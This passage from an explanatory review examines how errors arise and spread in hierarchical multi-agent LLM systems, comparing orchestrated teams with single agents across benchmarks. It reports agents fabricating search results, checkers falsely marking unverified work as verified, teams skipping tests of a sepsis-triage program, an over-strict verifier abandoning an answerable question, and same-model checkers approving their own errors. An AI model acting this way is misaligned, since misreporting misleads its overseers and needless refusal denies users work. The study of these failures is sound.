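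The controlled tests are better evidence. Li and colleagues kept the observation, subgoal and actor the same and changed only the extra information the actor received. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol handed control back to the planner 0.4% of the time without extra information and 94.5% with the relevant facts. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. In another test, giving a planner and actor from the GPT-5.6 family the true state of the game raised their success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%.

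In normal use nobody can supply the true state, so the proposed method, ConPAct, relies on disagreements between the two roles. It pauses the game, shows both roles the fields where they differ, and lets them discuss and revise their answers. On MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, this raised the success rate from 38.6% to 54.4%. In Sokoban it resolved 98.0% of disagreements, compared with 37.7% when only the actor could reconsider, so a one-way hand-off would have left most of them unresolved.

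Much of the problem comes from reading pictures. When the board was described in text, GPT-5.6 Sol's disagreement with itself fell from 41.6% to 2.5%. On desktop tasks, the method raised success by only about one percentage point. The two roles can also agree and both be wrong. In the website run, a planner and an actor that both read the empty output could easily have agreed that they were in the repository.

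### Cognition's case for full traces

The best-known objection to short hand-offs came from Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a guide to the company's principles, Yan argued in the 2025 post "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that agents should share their full traces and not just individual messages. A worker that receives only a short message lacks the context of earlier decisions and may misread its task. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's report on a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

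Yan's example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the background and another makes the bird, each has to choose a style without seeing the other's. The parts may not fit together even if both agents do good work and report on it truthfully. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* quotes Yan's underlying principle, "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." LangChain adds that such conflicts do more damage when agents write than when they read. Two researchers who read overlapping pages waste some effort, but two programmers who choose different data formats produce code that doesn't work.

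A full trace helps more with this problem than with a silent mistake. It shows the second worker which choices the first one made, and perhaps why. An auditor may not be able to work that out from the files. For a mistake like the one in the website run, the trace adds only the evidence that the first worker had already misread.

The main reply to Yan concerns how much text each agent has to process. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* considers five independent subtasks of 20,000 tokens each. A single agent doing them in order starts the last one with 80,000 tokens from the first four, and its context averages 50,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for separate workers. Sharing full traces would bring most of that text back. Epoch AI concedes, however, that systems with several agents tend to use more tokens in total. Its example also assumes independent subtasks,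 whereas Yan's objection is about subtasks that depend on each other's decisions.

Cognition has since adopted part of the reply. Its *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* explains that in a single long session "context accumulates, focus degrades", so each worker starts fresh in its own virtual machine. Workers test their own changes before reporting, and the main session resolves conflicts between them. Users can open any worker's session to inspect its work, so the details remain available without filling the main session's context.

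Ten months after the original post, Yan published a revision. Cognition summarizes it as saying that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but the writing stays in a single thread. One design goes against the advice to share everything. According to the blog gu-log, Cognition's code reviewer starts with a clean context and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. There is no comparison with a reviewer that had read the author's full trace, so these figures don't show that the clean context is the reason. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Cognition's managers and workers now handle tasks lasting a week, but that training models to delegate and communicate well remains difficult.

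## Errors that orchestration adds or passes on

An orchestrator can make mistakes that a single agent cannot. For example, it can give a worker the wrong question, or assume that one of its workers has tested the finished product when none has. It can also adopt a false belief, as any agent can, and then pass that belief to every worker it briefs.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the most detailed record of how such mistakes develop, covering 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 29 are from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialists such as a web surfer and a coder. Another 59 are from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question, and the last seven are from a mix of systems. Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It then recorded where the fault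 spread, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and it typically took another two-thirds of the run to show up as a failure. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

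In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 32 of these the evidence was there when the error was introduced. Agents acted on it in seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

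An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or a retry, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or other faulty state, and only four removed part of it.

That zero is less striking than it looks because the study included only failed runs, and Claude was looking for a fault whose consequences reached the failure. If a response had fully removed the faulty state, the fault would normally not have qualified. The figures on unused evidence have a milder form of the same problem, because runs in which agents used such evidence were more likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample.

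Claude also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. Starting a new worker in a fresh context has the same limitation if the orchestrator reuses the old brief.

These are one language model's judgements, and no one has measured how well they agree with human ones. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, the fault Claude identified was within one step of the labelled mistake. The study also has no single agents for comparison. Some of its findings would probably apply to them too, since the agents in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs also often failed to use information they had. But two of the patterns depend on having an orchestrator.

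### Garbled briefs

In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, about one in six, the manager garbled the task description or replaced it with another, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question.

Suppose a user asks how many albums a band released in the 1990s, but the orchestrator's brief to a worker leaves out the decade. The worker can count all the band's albums correctly, and a checker that reads the same brief can confirm the count. The orchestrator then receives a number, which is the expected type of answer. In eight of the ten runs, a check wrongly approved the result, and in six, the agents failed to ask for clarification when they should have.

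A fresh context makes this error harder to catch, because the worker has nothing to compare the brief with. Harnesses could easily reduce the risk by attaching the user's exact words to every brief, or at least by giving them to the checker. Claude judged that a statement of the task, written at the start and kept unchanged, would have been relevant to the fault in 64 of the 95 runs. Nobody reran the agents with such a statement, and it may not have prevented all of those failures.

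### New plans based on the old belief

Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger, which can flag that the team is stuck in a loop. This helps explain why a fault was flagged in 41% of its failed runs, compared with 25% of CaptainAgent's. The orchestrator then usually had the team try something else, but it kept the false assumption that had caused the first loop, and the team soon ended up in another.

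For instance, an orchestrator might work from the false assumption that a report is on a particular agency's website. After three failed searches, the ledger records a loop. The orchestrator then assigns one worker to browse the site's archive and, after that, another to try its search page. Each worker starts afresh and tries a different method, but both look in the wrong place because their briefs name the same website.

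To get out of the loop, the orchestrator would have to question the belief. A harness could require it to list the failed plan's assumptions and test one of them before replanning. Claude again judged that checking beliefs against the environment would have addressed 41 of the 95 faults in the study.

Some of the Magentic-One teams might have recovered with more time. In 16 of the 29 runs, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. This usually happened because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run.

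### Coordination and verification failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classify failures more broadly. With six expert annotators, they studied seven multi-agent frameworks and developed MAST, a list of 14 ways such systems fail. Its three categories are poor system design, misalignment between agents and faulty verification. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, though they used models from 2025 or earlier.

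*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown of failures that matches MAST's. Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% of the failures, but this figure overstates coordination's role. It includes agents whose actions contradict their reasoning (13.2%) and agents that wander off the task (7.4%), and either can happen with a single agent. The remaining failures in the category make up about 12% of the total, and most are failures to ask for clarification. Agents ignored another agent's input in 1.9% of cases and withheld information in 0.8%.

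Verification failures add up to 23.5%: stopping too early (6.2%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) and approving wrong work (9.1%). A single agent can fail in these ways too, but the failures matter more in a hierarchy that relies on checks between its layers.

A MAST label describes how a failure looked, which often isn't enough to tell what to fix. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applied the label for approving wrong work to 44 of its runs. The underlying faults included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted hand-offs. A checker would have needed the source of a claim to catch a fabrication, and the user's original question to catch a corrupted hand-off. Some remedies are still simple, and Cemri and colleagues report that correcting the agents' roles in ChatDev, a simulated software company, improved its success rate by 9.4%.

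### How a false claim spreads

The damage from a false claim depends on where it enters the team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) altered one agent's instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it.

The claim spread one agent at a time in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. In hub-shaped teams, where a supervisor exchanges messages with every worker, it spread to the whole team at once after the supervisor adopted it. In five of the six frameworks tested, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the claim.

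| Where the claim started | Agents that adopted it, LangGraph | Agents that adopted it, CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 100% | 100% |
| Worker | 9.7% | 15.9% |

The bottom row supports the case for hierarchy, since a worker's false claim seldom reached the other workers. The supervisor may have stopped such claims without recognising them as false, because workers in these teams communicate only through the supervisor and a claim it doesn't repeat goes no further. The top row shows the drawback, which is that the supervisor's own errors can reach every worker directly.

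Xie and colleagues also model what happens when an agent hears the claim from several others. If each passes it on with probability β, an agent that hears it from k of them adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

With β at 50%, one source convinces half of the agents and three sources convince 88%. Three workers who received the same brief can therefore make a false claim look well supported, even though it has only one origin.

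The experiment probably overstates how readily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was in the system instructions, which models learn to trust more than a worker's doubtful search result. The results are better evidence of how a claim spreads than of how often agents accept one.

In a fault-injection experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. In the flat teams, the correct information could arrive by another path.

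### Agents that check less in a team

A hierarchy can also fail because nobody tests the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The manager split a program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other, but everyone could read the shared files and run the program.

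In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to compromise. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

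According to a language model's review of the logs, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem after discovering it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

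Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix reduced the difference to 4 points. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, but the experimenters did not assign them at random. The model that labelled the logs also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

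Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The figures in the table are changes in the safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points. For the sepsis task, the safety score is the share of cases caught. The second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers and contain little misinformation, and its safety score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

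| Arrangement | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Teams with both a safety lead and a specification were the most reliable. For the news recommender, the lead alone helped little. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap between single agents and teams there, about 16%, and even that could be due to chance.

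Several more obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having coders review each other's modules, or having separate reviewers do it, did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. It seems to matter that one particular agent is responsible for safety and can act on what it finds.

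The safety score partly reflects a choice, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. A low score therefore doesn't prove a technical mistake. But teams that never ran the whole program could not have known what compromise they had made, and they would have missed ordinary bugs for the same reason.

### Layers built on the same model

Even a thorough checker may miss an error if it runs on the same model as the worker. In a fresh context, the checker doesn't see the worker's text, but it still has the same training and may misread the same evidence in the same way.

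In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For example, if a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, tripling the odds means it accepts 82% of its own.

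Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it repeated essentially the same error in 79% of cases. The models tested are far weaker than the ones that run most agents, and reading a scan differs from checking a program, but the experiment still shows that a fresh context doesn't make a second judgement independent.

Repeated checks help less when they miss the same errors. In the earlier five-part example, a second, independent check raised the highest possible success rate from 59% to 76%. If both checks miss the same failures, the maximum stays at 59%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a general version of this limit and concludes that developers must test a checker on the worker model's own errors. A checker can be excellent at finding deliberately inserted errors and still miss the ones its own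 model tends to make.

Using different models for different layers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

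Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models pick the same tempting wrong option, and if the official answer is wrong, two models that answer correctly will be counted as making the same error. The overlap also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 2% of the time for one pair and 47% for another. A developer who wants an independent checker therefore has to measure the overlap, since choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee independence.

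*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines teams of agents, including one in which an orchestrator wrote code and four reviewers with different roles commented on it over several rounds. The reviewers' scores converged and changed less each round. This is weak evidence of homogenization, since good revisions should also bring reviewers into agreement. The security results are stronger evidence. The teams produced fewer security flaws overall but amplified certain kinds that the agents tended to overlook. Teams that mixed models had the same problem.

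An orchestrator that counts votes can treat shared errors as confirmation. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate the effect for nine workers who vote yes or no and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.0% of cases. If the workers share misleading evidence in one case out of ten, and it makes each of them wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases overall. That figure rises slightly, to 12.4%, if three team leaders each collect three votes and report only the majority. It stays at 11.6% if the leaders report their vote counts.

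When stronger misleading evidence makes each worker wrong 90% of the time, even unanimous verdicts are wrong in 24% of cases. An orchestrator that checks only close votes would never examine these verdicts. These numbers come from a formula and depend on the chosen rates, but they show why a hierarchy should record which workers relied on the same source.

A checker that runs on the same model as the worker can still be useful if it does something the worker didn't. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists possible advantages, such as looking up one disputed claim or comparing the results of several attempts. It also notes that blind spots remain when a necessary claim goes unexamined or the available evidence can't settle it.

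Jin and colleagues found some support for narrow checks of this kind. When a model's second answer disagreed with its first, they had it state the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the body was affected. A fresh call then examined the image for that difference alone, without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

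Better workers may make the checker's job harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as authors and checkers and found that stronger authors' errors were harder to detect. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy for a checker to spot, while a stronger model's wrong answer is more likely to be consistent. A developer who upgrades the workers should therefore retest the checker, even if it hasn't changed.

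## Flat and hierarchical agents compared

Orchestration stops some errors and introduces others. To find out which effect is larger, researchers compare hierarchical agents with a flat agent, a single ReAct loop that does the whole task. A fair comparison gives both the same model, tools, task prompts and total computation. Many comparisons don't meet all of these conditions. The hierarchical agents may include a stronger model, be told to check their sources when the flat agent isn't, or use several times as many tokens.

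Even in a fair comparison, a higher success rate would not show that a hierarchical agent contains errors better than a flat one, because it might make fewer mistakes rather than recover from more of them. Suppose every run without a mistake succeeds, and a flat agent makes mistakes in half of its runs but rescues a fifth of those, for a success rate of 60%. A hierarchical agent could reach 70% by making mistakes in only 37.5% of runs and rescuing the same fraction, or by making mistakes in half of its runs and rescuing 40% of those.

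### Measuring how far an error spreads

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, propose two measures that could tell such cases apart. Let eₜ be 1 if the agent errs at step t, by breaking one of the task's constraints or leaving a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The Error Propagation Rate at a distance of k steps is

EPRₖ = P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) − P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 0).

If EPR₃ is 0.4, an error is 40 percentage points more likely three steps after another error than three steps after a correct step. The Propagation Attenuation Coefficient (PAC) measures how quickly the probability of another error falls in the steps after an error. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) against k, with the sign reversed. A higher PAC means faster recovery.

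The gaps of 37 and 53 points in Rahman and colleagues' coding runs are values of EPR₁. Differences in difficulty between runs can inflate this measure too. In the earlier example of nine easy runs and one hard one, EPR would be 0.49 at every distance and PAC would be zero, as if errors never wore off. Researchers comparing architectures should therefore look at how much EPR falls between short and long distances.

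PAC also depends on the background error rate. Suppose an error adds 40 percentage points of risk at the next step, and the extra risk halves with each step after that. Measured over five steps, an agent with a 1% background rate has a PAC of about 0.62, and one with a 10% rate has a PAC of 0.35, even though the added risk fades equally fast for both.

Zeng and colleagues devised the measures for a trained controller that handles simulated household and Minecraft tasks. The controller checks each candidate action against the current subgoal and the overall instruction, and picks another if the fit is poor. It improved success by 5.65% to 9% on three benchmarks. The main comparisons of language-model teams use success rates and cruder error counts.

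### Five architectures on six benchmarks

The most quoted of these comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The group, from Google and MIT, published it in December 2025 and later revised it to add two coding benchmarks. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides a single agent, there are four kinds of team:

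- **Independent:** three agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three workers over as many as five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages with each other.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for three of the teams.

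| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
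| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |

Centralized teams had the largest gain, from 34.9% of questions to 63.1% on financial analysis, a relative increase of 80.8%. Independent teams had the largest loss, a relative drop of 70% on crafting. The average change over all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues held the prompts and tools fixed and meant to match computation as well, but the teams used far more of it. Independent teams used 58% more tokens than a single agent, centralized teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. A single agent was also limited to 10 iterations of reasoning and tool use, while a centralized team's three workers could take three each in each of five rounds, or 45 in all. Nobody knows how a single agent with 45 iterations would have done on the financial questions, which typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. But a worker that has to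 report back after three iterations is poorly suited to a task made of one long chain of actions.

### Error amplification of 17.2 and 4.4

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1, and centralized teams by 4.4. They attribute the low figure for centralized teams to the orchestrator, which checks the workers' output before combining it. People often cite these figures as proof that hierarchy contains errors.

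These figures are estimated from errors in the run records, or traces, and are relative to a single agent, which is set to 1.0. An error in a trace may do no harm, because another agent gets that part right or the final step ignores it. A team also writes more text than a single agent, so it has more chances to make errors.

Dividing a team's task failure rate by a single agent's necessarily gives a much smaller figure. On the four original benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so the ratio would be only 1.87 even if a team failed every task. The published averages imply ratios of about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralized ones. The study's separate measure of factual errors gives different results again.

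| Compared with a single agent | Independent teams | Centralized teams |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the traces | 17.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Failed tasks | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |
| Factual errors | 1.05 times | About 0.77 times (average for all teams with some cross-checking) |

Centralized teams make over four times as many errors as a single agent by one measure, but about a quarter fewer by another.

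Since the single agent is the baseline, any value above 1 means the team did worse than one agent alone. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 supports adding an orchestrator to a group of agents that would otherwise not communicate. But 4.4 is still above 1, so taken at face value, it is a reason not to replace a single agent with a hierarchy.

The trace-level figure also does not track the harm done. Independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, yet they solved 57% more of the financial tasks than single agents did. In the study's regression, amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's score was significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead explains the differences between architectures better than the spread of errors does.

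### The 45% threshold

The study's main conclusion is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The table roughly fits this. On the three benchmarks where single agents scored above 45%, teams did better than the single agent in only one of nine results, compared with five of nine on the other benchmarks.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker. The threshold is a ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other, the interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score, has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary calculation but 0.105 after correcting for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's score survives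 that correction. But that coefficient only shows that tasks which are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team.

Chance could also produce some of the pattern. On the two coding benchmarks, each model attempted only 20 tasks per architecture, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent whose score is inflated by chance is more likely to land above 45%, and the inflated score also makes the team look worse by comparison.

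The full regression has an R² of 0.373 in cross-validation, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in success. A simpler version, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. All the measures of coordination together therefore add 0.013, far less than the full regression's standard deviation of 0.17 across different parts of the data. The regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. When the researchers applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three, but another team did better in each case.

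### Comparisons at equal budgets

In 2025, Anthropic reported a larger gain for its research system than any in Kim and colleagues' table. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in internal tests. A language model judged the answers. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance.

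Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. The factor of 15 compares the team with a chat, not with a single research agent, so it doesn't show how many more tokens the team uses than a single agent would. A reasonable defence of the team is that a single agent may be unable to use that many tokens well once its context fills up. If so, separate contexts help by making the extra tokens useful, and they could do this without containing errors.

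*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five team designs under a fixed budget of thinking tokens. Each question requires several linked facts, and the models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) answered from memory or supplied text, without tools. The table shows average accuracy for a single agent, a sequence of workers under a planner, and a debate.

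| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Planner and sequence of workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The 100-token row means little because hardly any reasoning takes place at that budget. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best, and it used fewer tokens than the teams. Most teams caught up at large budgets, but the sequence of workers, the design closest to a hierarchy, did not.

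Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents pass on. If M is computed from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reader of the full context can do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages. Real models are not perfect readers, as Tran and Kiela point out. The argument also doesn't cover most tool-using agents, because a worker that runs a search or a test brings back an observation that was never in C.

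When 30% of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's context were replaced with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequence of workers, but at 70% the workers did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to the clutter in a real agent's history, left the single agent ahead throughout.

Teams lost some right answers during hand-offs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 of the harder questions right when working alone but wrong when working as a team. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent also lost the right answer this way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

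*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a team that had Claude Haiku 4.5 as its orchestrator with a single Haiku agent that kept revising its work until it had spent as much money as the team. The team did better at understanding many long documents, writing long surveys and filling in tables from the web, but not at finding the cause of a system failure. On the surveys, the single agent scored 26.2 with its normal budget and 31.3 with the larger one, while the team scored 40.5, so extra spending alone accounted for about a third of the gap. However, the comparison did not hold the model fixed, because the orchestrator could choose workers from six models, including Haiku.

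### Current models under an orchestrator

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the comparison most relevant to agents in use today. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks whose evidence was spread over files, databases, documents and the web. Flat and orchestrated agents had the same model, the same tools and the same limits of 300 steps and 600 model calls. In the orchestrated agents, a planner without tools divided the question, specialists worked in their own contexts and returned condensed results, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back.

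| Models | Behaviour as single agents | Change in accuracy with orchestration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Look at the data before answering | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without using any tool | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Look, but often give up | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

A low starting score alone did not predict a gain from orchestration. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both started at 21% to 25%, but orchestration added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini. GPT-5.5 had been answering 54% of the questions without opening anything, and the planner's requirement for evidence stopped this. When Sourati and colleagues forced a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool first, or to make as many calls as the team, it closed at most 37% of the gap. It tended to run one action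 and then repeat the answer it already had. The comparison held the model and tools fixed, and the large gain came from correcting GPT-5.5's habit of answering without evidence, not from stopping a mistake in one part from reaching another.

With orchestration, the strongest models were less accurate and cost more to run. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to say whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Alone, it answered correctly in four calls. With orchestration, its verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that the answer could not be determined.

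More often the verifier was too lenient, approving 87% of these models' wrong answers. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a team normally answers only after the verifier accepts its work, and errors that the verifier caught and the specialists fixed no longer count as wrong answers. The loss in accuracy doesn't depend on that figure, though. The same teams completed more of the steps that the benchmarks expect. Their process score rose by 11 points while their accuracy fell by 5, so evaluating the process alone would have shown an improvement.

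### Separable search, dependent planning and coding

Sorted by the kind of task, the results conflict less than the averages suggest.

Hierarchies do best when a question divides into parts that workers can research separately. For a financial question, one worker can read the news, another the company's filings and a third can study its operations, so a wrong figure in one report doesn't affect the other two. Even on such questions, containment may explain only a small part of the benefit. Independent teams, in which no agent checks another, got about 70% of the centralized teams' gain (57% against 81%). Extra attempts and reading seem to account for most of the gain.

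Many search tasks are not separable in this sense. In Tran and Kiela's questions, each fact is needed to find the next, and the single agent usually did at least as well. Sourati and colleagues found the same with current models. Orchestration lowered the strongest models' scores by 6 to 12 points on tasks that link a database to documents and web searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, an orchestrator raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%.

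Teams did worst on planning tasks in which every action depends on the last. In PlanCraft, each item an agent crafts changes the inventory available for the next, and all four kinds of team lost between 39% and 70%. A task with this kind of dependence can still be divided, as the million-step Tower of Hanoi run showed. But that run's harness gave every call the exact position and a correct strategy, while PlanCraft's workers had to coordinate through messages.

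Tests with simulated bodies suggest that supervision matters more as tasks get longer. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which describes a system for open-world games, reports that adding visual checks, a structured memory, local recovery and replanning barely changed success on short tasks but raised it from 10.7% to 25.0% on long ones. The comparison is clean because the low-level controller and the model above it stayed the same. If the additions stopped errors from accumulating, we would expect this pattern. However, both versions have two layers, so the result favours checking and recovery over delegation without checks, and doesn't compare a hierarchy with a flat agent. The percentages would also fit 3 and 7 successes in 28 runs, and if that is the sample, chance could easily explain the difference.

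*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, includes a flat baseline. With a single subgoal, the robot's control policy succeeded 85.4% of the time alone and 80.2% under an orchestrator with a checker. The orchestrated version held up better than the policy alone as subgoals were added, but its success rate still fell to 58.4% with two and 8.3% with five. If each subgoal had independently succeeded 80.2% of the time, the rates would have been 64% and 33%. Either later subgoals were harder or problems in one subgoal still affected the next. Detecting a failure helps little if the policy can't redo the failed part. Giving the checker privileged information raised success at five subgoals only to 11.1%, so poor detection was probably not the main limit.

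Flat agents compare better with hierarchies in coding, because tests and error messages already supply much of what a checker would add. Rahman and colleagues' single agents usually recovered from mistakes in software engineering, which leaves fewer errors for a hierarchy to correct. On SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues' centralized teams did about as well as single agents on average, but results varied widely by model. With an orchestrator, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. These figures are imprecise, with only 20 tasks each. Anthropic's experience is consistent with the average result. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes such teams as less effective for tightly interdependent work such as coding.

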